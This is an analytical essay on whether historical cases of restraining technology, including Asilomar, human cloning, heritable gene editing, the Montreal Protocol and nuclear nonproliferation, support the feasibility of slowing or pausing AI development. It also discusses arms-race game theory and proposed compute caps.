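# Historical precedents for restraining dangerous technology in the debate over AI

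## What is history supposed to show about restraining technology?

Some researchers and campaigners want governments and companies to slow or stop work on the most powerful AI systems, because they fear these systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction. People who debate whether this is feasible, rather than whether it is desirable, often cite history. One side argues that someone will build any sufficiently valuable technology, whatever the rest of the world wants. The other argues that societies often practise restraint, meaning they decide to delay, limit or give up a technology they could have developed or used sooner.

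Four precedents come up often in the debate. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another. Many countries ban the cloning of human beings, and scientists have largely avoided it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

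### Three uses of a precedent

People often cite these cases to make different arguments. The most modest is an existence proof, which uses a past case to show only that restraint is possible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling for a temporary halt to training the largest AI models, said that "society has hit pause on other technologies". Its examples, given in a footnote, were human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. One case is enough for an existence proof, provided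 that people were able to build the technology, had reason to want it, and chose to hold back. Eugenics is an odd example, since governments practised it for decades before giving it up.

A base rate, the frequency with which restraint succeeded among all comparable cases, is harder to establish. Anyone who wants to say how likely restraint is for AI needs something like it. It requires a defensible rule for what counts as comparable and a set of cases chosen without regard to how they ended.

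Others use a precedent as a model for institutions or rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear treaty and its inspectorate as one of the clearest analogues for controlling advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys the termination clauses of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and reports that none sets out criteria for voiding the whole treaty. These clauses therefore offer no model for an AI agreement that would lapse once the danger has passed. Anyone who proposes copying an institution has to show that it caused the restraint and that the conditions it depended on also hold for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours building the capacity for a worldwide halt, concedes that there are "no perfect historical analogies" for one. It also notes that the infrastructure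 behind dangerous AI has many harmless uses, which makes monitoring harder than for other technologies.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how scholars draw a lesson from the failed plans of the 1940s to hand nuclear technology to an international body. They infer that a transformative technology can briefly lead people to take radical ideas seriously. That inference falls well short of showing that such a technology can be restrained.

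### The claim that technology is inevitable

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a careful version of the opposing view, conjecturing that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. The conjecture gives no date, so it allows for very long delays.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*. Writing for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, they compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but it still reaches the valley floor. They offer two main kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often invent the same thing independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process that still produces the world's aluminium.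 The second is that societies with no contact develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army.

They also address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal, gas and oil did nearly the same job at nearly the same price. They accept human cloning as an apparently genuine exception, but a weak one, since cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to prevent it. They add that Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery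 designs at home, and the United States gave up trying to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

This evidence is weaker than the confident title suggests. Nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so simultaneous invention is little evidence of what happens when a society forbids the work. The press, the machines and the encryption software already existed when the authorities moved against them, so these cases are failures to stop a technology from spreading rather than failures to prevent its first development. Barnett and colleagues also rule out only giving up a technology altogether, and concede that delaying or regulating it may be possible even where it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

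In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago objects that the thesis is unfalsifiable. When a technology arrives early, he argues, defenders of the thesis conclude that it offered no decisive advantage, and when a technology was possible but nobody developed it, they conclude that it was not decisively important. This objection seems to me only partly fair, because the defenders do say that a technology with large and immediate advantages that people nevertheless gave up would count against their thesis.

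The test is hard to apply in advance because nobody can measure the advantages of a technology that does not yet exist.

A more practical version of the claim rests on current rivalry between companies and between states. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company holds back, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy holds back, authoritarian states will carry on. He does think a slight slowdown is possible, because democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to work more carefully. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that believing AI will transform society creates pressure to build it first, so a prediction that AI is inevitable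 can help produce the race it describes.

### From "relinquishment" to slowing down AI

The computer scientist Bill Joy made an early case for restraint in an essay for Wired (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, above all because their products might be able to copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they could not be built in time and would be at least as dangerous as the threats. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

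Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the country reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so it was safer without them. Such restraint rests on self-interest and doesn't require trust in a rival. But the case is a poor guide to verifying that parties to an agreement comply, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. Joy expected verification to be the hard part. Nuclear work had been fairly easy to divide into civil and military, and radioactivity made tests detectable, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for commercial reasons.

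Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, revived the argument for people already worried about AI. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, complained of a double standard: her colleagues would spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields), yet they dismissed slowing AI down as hopelessly ambitious. She counts three things as slowing down:

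- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, for instance through a fall in funding;
- moving effort from work that leads more directly to danger into other work;
- halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

She begins with technologies that nobody wants. If a machine would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, a well-informed person has no economic incentive to build it. But the makers may be mistaken about the danger, or may gain in the short run, so she turns to technologies with substantial economic value that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, human cloning, geoengineering, recreational drugs and much medical research. She also lists the strep A vaccine, for which American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to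 the 2000s while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year.

Grace offers these as guesses, and they vary in quality. Fracking is an awkward example because American companies have used it extensively, and she wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are just not very useful. The list suggests cases that might show restraint is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often restraint happens, because she was looking for technologies that had slowed down. She adds that valuable technologies also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

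Grace argues that people coordinate in more ordinary ways than the world treaty her opponents tend to picture, which every party would be tempted to break. Almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it is a bad idea, and almost nobody wears Victorian dress in the street, because it would look strange. Stigma and local laws can also produce coordination without any central organisation. She has the impression that countries with quite different cultures have become similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list. She notes that human cloning and genetic modification are still barely pursued, even though she thinks they would make a country more competitive. Barnett and colleagues would dispute the facts of those cases, answering that the competitive advantage was too distant to tempt anyone.

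### Is AI an arms race?

The most common objection to restraint is that a country or company that slows down will lose to one that does not. Grace answers with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build the technology. Each player who builds loses 1. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other, and if both built, neither takes anything.

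Grace works through the case of *p* = 0.5. The table gives one player's expected payoff in that case and the general formula that follows from her rules.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20*p* (−1 at *p* = 0.5) | −1 − 10*p* (−6 at *p* = 0.5) |

At *p* = 0.5, each player does best by matching the other. Building alone is worse than neither side building (−1 against 0), but if the other side builds, building too is better than holding back (−6 against −10).

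Grace's essay does not give the thresholds between the different kinds of game, but they follow from her payoffs. If the other player holds back, building is better when 9 − 20*p* > 0, or *p* < 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* > −10, or *p* < 0.9. So below 0.45 a player should always build, and the game is the familiar arms race. Between 0.45 and 0.9 a player should do whatever the other does. Above 0.9 AI is like the sand that nobody eats, and a player should never build it.

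The middle range supports the case for restraint less than it may seem to. Under the same payoffs, a player who is unsure what the other will do does better by building at *p* = 0.5 once the chance that the other builds exceeds 20%. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if each side is at least 80% confident that the other will hold back, which is why verification matters so much even to players who would both prefer to stop. At *p* = 0.75 the required confidence falls to 20%.

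The model also assumes that both players agree about *p*, which is plainly not true of AI. If one player puts the risk at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, the optimist will build regardless, and the pessimist, seeing this, should build too, despite expecting a loss of 7. A single confident player is therefore enough to start a race among everyone whose estimate is below 0.9. That threshold depends on treating defeat by a rival as being as bad as extinction, with a loss of 10 for each. If defeat meant a loss of only 2, the threshold would drop to 0.5. The game also leaves out additional players, differences in speed and the possibility of communication, and Grace stresses that she made the numbers up.

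Grace also tried a richer model, in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival spends nothing on safety. A player still does best by putting everything into safety and losing the race, because half the benefit of that work passes to the rival who wins. The result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Grace claims only that the right response to a race is not obvious, and she has kept to that position. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared AI developers to people on thin ice, where one person is tempted to sprint for fear that a clumsier neighbour will. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argued that going fast is not clearly good even for the selfish.

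### Technologies that nobody built

Four months before Grace's essay, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas published a broader historical survey, *Paths Untaken* (2022), on Verfassungsblog. Grace drew on his work for her list, so the two collections are not independent evidence. Some of his cases are delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Others are projects that governments dropped, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, which complicates Barnett and colleagues' use of nuclear weapons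 as a test case. Maas also includes an AI project, a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" that the American military research agency DARPA ended in the early 1990s. He estimates that his full list contains about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation.

Maas argues that even a long list of cases understates how often technology has been restrained, because of a selection effect, in which some cases are more likely than others to be recorded. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while weapons that nobody built get a brief mention at most. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

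Some technologies, however, went unused because they really could not have worked or cost too much. A reader of the essay made this objection about one of its examples, the early electric car. Maas had given a cultural explanation for its decline after the 1900s, that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The reader thought batteries were a far more likely explanation, and pointed out that their energy density had risen roughly fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since short range was part of what gave electric cars their image, and a different image might have attracted the investment to improve them. Even so, people did not choose to forgo a technology if it was held back by weak batteries or, like the shuttle, no one had thought of it.

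Maas accepts much of this. He grants that some projects ended because they seemed unviable or too expensive and others because of political infighting, and he finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only "a few cases". Those few may be enough to show that restraint is possible. The problem is more serious for estimating a base rate. Including the hidden cases that Maas has in mind would raise the apparent rate of restraint, while removing the merely impractical projects would lower it. A list of technologies that people delayed or dropped also leaves out failed attempts at restraint.

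Past restraint was easier where a technology needed long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it. Maas judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI, and concluded that history "does not provide a blueprint". AI now fits the first condition even less, as Amodei speaks of trillions of dollars a year to be made from it. But public dislike may be growing, since Amodei also sees a backlash developing.

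In *No True Scotland* (2026), Maas returns to the question of which cases should count. People often dismiss examples from premodern societies because, they say, these were not truly technological civilisations. Maas considers five ways of defining such a civilisation (monuments and other familiar trappings, enduring art, the welfare of the people, resilience against rivals, and contribution to the industrial revolution) and finds each arbitrary or too vague to settle which cases matter. He proposes admitting evidence broadly and weighing it afterwards, though he grants that recent societies more like our own may teach us more.

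It is reasonable to ask determinists in particular to count premodern societies. Barnett and colleagues cite the Aztecs as evidence that societies converge, so they cannot consistently exclude premodern evidence against convergence. Drago observes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. However, including premodern societies is more useful for judging whether technology follows a single path than for judging whether people can restrain it. There is no sign that the Aztecs decided against carts because they feared the effects.

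## How far were recombinant DNA research and human cloning restrained, and why?

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut DNA molecules with enzymes, splice a chosen gene into a carrier such as a virus or a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), and put the carrier into a host cell, which copies the gene as it divides. In the early 1970s they usually used *E. coli* as the host, a bacterium that grows fast in the laboratory. Much of the worry arose because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut.

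### From a halted experiment to a set of rules

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells in culture cancerous, into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object that the bacteria might carry cancer genes into people's intestines. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and cancelled the experiment in early 1972. The technique then became much easier, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a Gordon Conference, a small scientific meeting with unpublished proceedings, about an enzyme that let researchers join DNA from almost any two organisms. Participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and a slimmer majority voted to publish the request.

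Berg's restraint had not stopped anyone else. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists asking for plasmids wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

The Academy put Berg in charge of a study group. In July 1974, the group called for a moratorium on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. It urged only caution about inserting random fragments of animal DNA into bacteria, because its members disagreed about the danger. Their nearest precedent was a 1940 agreement among physicists not to publish results that might help the Axis powers build an atomic bomb.

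Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, state that scientists universally observed the moratorium, despite widespread consternation about it. Both writers helped lead the effort, and no inspectors were checking, so their claim means that nobody knows of a violation. There was some informal policing; for example, one supplier enclosed a notice with its enzymes forbidding customers to use them for the suspended experiments.

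In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers met at Asilomar to decide what should happen next. Some feared that any list of dangerous experiments would become a permanent ban, while others feared that governments would impose a ban if the scientists did nothing. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions to match. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, also suggested breeding bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

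The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research go ahead under one of four levels of containment. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind airlocks and showering before leaving at the highest. The statement recommended deferring a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes or of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

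The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. Many biologists thought the first draft was too lax, and 48 signed a protest before the NIH tightened it. The agency had no power to regulate, but it could make compliance a condition of its grants. Several bills to regulate the research failed in Congress, partly because scientists lobbied against them, but some cities, such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, added their own rules. When later workshops and experiments found no sign of the feared super-pathogens, the NIH relaxed the guidelines. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum at good high schools.

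The restraint on recombinant DNA research was brief and partial. The conference that ended the moratorium took place seven months after the call for it. By Peterson's account, however, experiments resumed only when the guidelines appeared, nearly two years after the call, and by then one observer was warning that scientists were "close to mutiny". Even if the pause lasted that long, biologists delayed a few lines of work and then continued under rules that loosened as evidence came in.

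### Grace's comparison with AI

Grace studied the episode in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. She wanted to know whether efforts to prepare for dangerous AI were unrealistically ambitious. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she picked six features that make such efforts look unpromising and checked whether Asilomar had shared them.

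| Feature | Grace's finding on Asilomar |
|---|---|
| The problem is new | Partly. The organisms were new, but mutants, introduced species and ordinary pathogens offered some guide. AI risk is probably newer. |
| Few eminent scientists are worried | No. Leading figures in the field ran the effort, although others, such as James Watson, came to oppose it. |
| The risk is complex to predict | Yes. Scientists argued from intuition and speculation, much as people do about AI. |
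| The precautions are useful only if the danger is real | Mostly. The exception was better laboratory safety. |
| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes. Nobody can easily recall an organism that has escaped. |
| Action starts fifteen years or more ahead | No. The experiments were already feasible. |

Grace found that AI differed most from recombinant DNA in scientific concern and in timing, but both differences now look smaller. In 2015 she wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk. By 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute's staff were consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, as they drafted the letter. Most people working on AI safety in 2015 were preparing for dangers at least fifteen years away, and eleven of those years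 have now passed.

The conference met its immediate aims, since scientists kept to the moratorium, agreed on recommendations and then largely followed them. But the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so the conference can't have averted them. Grace found that scientists still disagreed about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975.

Grace also asked what would have happened if the dangers had been real. If organisms escaped from a laboratory about once a month and new precautions halved the chance, the precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the escape of one that destroys civilisation by only about a month. The actual safeguards were also weaker than people thought, because the supposedly disabled *E. coli* was less disabled than its makers believed. Grace thinks the scientists could have moved many experiments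 into stricter categories if the risks had looked somewhat worse, but she is unsure whether they would have shut down a large part of their own field. That question matters most for AI, and we can't answer it by studying a conference about a harmless technology.

Informal pressure was a major reason scientists complied. Nobody had assigned Pollack to look for hazards, and no authority enforced the moratorium. Grace also lists the small size of the field, the support of funding bodies and the fear that Congress would step in as reasons. At the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened the audience by explaining who would be liable if someone got hurt, and the participants produced their recommendations the next day.

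Companies were not formally required to follow the NIH guidelines, but Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities. She credits social pressure, commercial incentives and larger safety budgets. Peterson adds that Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announce that it would approve recombinant products only if their developers had followed the guidelines. Companies that ignored them therefore risked being unable to sell their products.

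Recombinant DNA research had little commercial involvement in 1975. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because competition is fiercer. Since Grace wrote, AI has become even less like recombinant DNA research at the time of Asilomar, in both commercial involvement and the size of the field.

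Her study also gives reasons to doubt the scientists' judgement. They tended to think that their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been at stake.

### What the scientists left out

*CRISPR Democracy* (Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015) argues that Asilomar is a poor model because the scientists chose which risks to consider. They discussed accidental escapes from laboratories, which they knew how to contain. They excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. When companies began to sell genetically modified crops, the neglected questions led to lawsuits, boycotts, wrecked field trials and trade disputes.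 Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy "in private". *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) adds that such self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has created distrust in the long run.

Berg and Singer answer that the omissions were deliberate because time was short, the applications were speculative, and public health was the urgent matter. They also think that openness about the hazards helped build public support for a measured approach and avoided restrictive national legislation. Jasanoff and her co-authors, however, don't accept the absence of legislation as a measure of success, because preventing it was one of the scientists' aims.

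The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the conference depended on keeping to scientific questions, and she notes that a similar process for stem cells failed because the dispute was about values. But the narrow agenda also left out weapons and commercial interests. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. He also reports that, a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick.

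The critics' most useful point for the AI debate is that nearly everyone with a vote at Asilomar wanted the research to continue. Asilomar is therefore decent evidence that researchers will accept a short delay, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a long one.

### The Asilomar model in AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference on AI at the same site. It produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary commitments on research, ethics and longer-term issues. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the institute took the original conference's name and repeated its faults by letting the people who build a technology set the terms on which others debate it. They also find many of the principles vague. For example, one calls for a "healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers but doesn't define "healthy".

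The AI principles also followed only part of the biologists' approach. The biologists sorted experiments into classes and postponed some of them, and their funder, the NIH, could enforce these decisions. The AI principles postponed no particular kind of experiment, and no body comparable to the NIH could enforce them.

The order of events also differed. The 1970s moratorium gave scientists time to write rules, whereas the AI principles came six years before the institute's 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Asked whether anything like this had happened before, the institute pointed to Asilomar and said that scientists "had halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology". Those scientists had halted only some of the experiments, and they had volunteered to halt their own work. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed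 the key methods, were among those who signed the call for a moratorium. The 2023 letter was mostly a request to other people, and no leading AI company announced a pause in response.

An anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 showed how much harder agreement has become in biology as well. About 300 people from six continents attended, but they adopted no common position. Small groups drafted statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of the attendees had endorsed. These include a condemnation of biological weapons and a proposal for tiered access to the data behind biological AI models. Cobb reports that there was no debate about editing human embryos and little about gain-of-function research.

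In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), University of Michigan virologist Michael Imperiale said one reason for the difference is that very few people could do the work in 1975, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. Participants also discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of the model's publication a user had put the data back and posted the new version online.

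### Human cloning

Cloning a person would produce a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. Researchers would replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and then implant the resulting embryo in a womb. Scottish scientists made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Researchers can also clone human embryos for their stem cells rather than to produce a child, and many governments treat this research separately.

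No worldwide treaty bans either practice. A 1998 protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits reproductive cloning, and many countries, including Britain, have national bans. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

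The United States has no federal law against cloning a person. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, a provision in the annual budget, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos but does not restrict privately funded work. The FDA claims authority over any attempt to clone a person, and some states, such as California, prohibit human cloning.

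The 2023 pause letter describes its precedents, including human cloning, as technologies "with potentially catastrophic effects on society". That description fits cloning badly, because people objected to it mainly on grounds of human dignity and the health of the child. The more serious problem with the precedent is that people gave up little by forgoing cloning, since few would-be parents would want a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues reasonably call cloning a weak exception to their thesis.

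The UN vote partly supports them. Governments broadly agreed that nobody should clone babies, but they split over cloning embryos for research, which promised medical benefits. Britain and China were among those that voted against the declaration.

Law is unlikely to explain all of the restraint in the United States, because a privately funded clinic in a permissive state could clone a person without breaking any federal statute on cloning. The physical danger explains the restraint at least as well. Most cloned animal embryos die before birth, and a doctor who tried the procedure on people would risk killing or harming children, being sued and losing their career. Cloning still shows that restraint is possible, but only for something dangerous that few people wanted.

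### Heritable gene editing

Changing the genes of an embryo, and so of all its descendants, is a harder test of restraint because many more people might want it. Parents could use it to spare their children an inherited disease, or perhaps one day to give them advantages. In 2015, after scientists in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos in the laboratory, Berg, Baltimore and other prominent biologists proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes.

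The restraint on implanting edited human embryos did not hold completely. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law, from 2021, to cover implanting edited or cloned human embryos.

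One determined scientist was thus enough to defeat a voluntary norm, and the authorities acted only after children had been born. China's response is still some evidence against the assumption that authoritarian states will always press ahead when others hold back, but it is weak evidence because there is little sign that the Chinese government saw any strategic gain in edited babies.

Heritable editing is illegal in most countries, as Cobb notes, and a series of international summits has opposed it. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium, but investors were still backing start-ups in the field. Manhattan Genomics, an American start-up founded that year, set out to correct disease-causing genes in embryos. Another, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding in October, with backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the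 cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at countries where it might be allowed to work, including the United Arab Emirates. The company says its current work is laboratory research into whether embryo editing can be made safe.

The main obstacle to such companies in the United States is another budget provision. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and it has to renew the ban in each year's spending bill.

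## What did treaties achieve on ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons, and why?

No worldwide treaty forbids human cloning or heritable gene editing, so restraint in those fields depends on national laws and professional norms. Governments did sign binding agreements with numerical limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons, and in the nuclear case they also let foreign inspectors in.

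### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

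The original treaty limited CFCs but did not ban them. Richer countries had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so officials could calculate it from factory and customs records without tracking the products that contained CFCs. Poorer countries that used little had ten extra years to comply.

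Staying out of the ozone treaty limited a country's trade. From 1990, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped exporting to them, so each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund that pays the extra costs poorer countries face in switching to other chemicals.

Members can also tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a vote that binds them all, without each country ratifying the change. As the evidence against CFCs grew, they agreed in 1990 to end consumption in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries followed in 2010. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

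Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering, though slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The last full scientific assessment, published in 2022, projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the assessment also estimated that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, but found higher emissions than expected of several chemicals, including some CFCs that factories still use as raw materials.

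A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the next year's hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps measure the hole, attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

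### The CFC-11 violation

The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, and in the 2010s some of those reports were wrong. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues announced in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese factories using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Scientists then used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

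Verification eventually worked, but it took about six years and depended on scientists who were sampling the air anyway. They could detect the violations because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace. Delay also matters less for ozone, since a few years of illegal foam production set back the recovery only slightly, whereas people who fear superintelligence think one violation could be fatal. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are now losing the ability to track the ozone recovery.

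### Does AI have an equivalent of the substitutes?

CFCs were unusually well suited to a treaty. Scientists could measure the ozone loss, and the American government calculated that the skin cancers avoided would be worth far more than the cuts would cost. A few dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Other chemicals could replace CFCs in most uses, though many were not ready for sale in 1987. The treaty itself gave companies a reason to develop them, so a lack of finished substitutes need not rule out an agreement.

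AI is most like CFCs in depending on a small number of producers, since very few companies make the most advanced chips. The biggest difference is that the harm from CFCs could be measured, while an AI catastrophe has not happened and so can't be. People disagree about whether AI has substitutes.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, argues that less general systems could supply nearly all the benefits people want. He proposes capping the computation used to train a single neural network at around GPT-4's level, roughly 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Narrow systems can be superhuman well below that level. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. A developer could also use half the permitted computation for general training and half for a specialism,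 then link several such systems through language people can read. None of the components would be both very general and superhuman, although the combination might be. If some benefit did require a superhuman general system, people could build one later, once they knew how to make it safe.

Aguirre concedes that such systems may take more work to build and may be less powerful than a single giant network. He also concedes that enough of them, connected together, might be dangerously capable.

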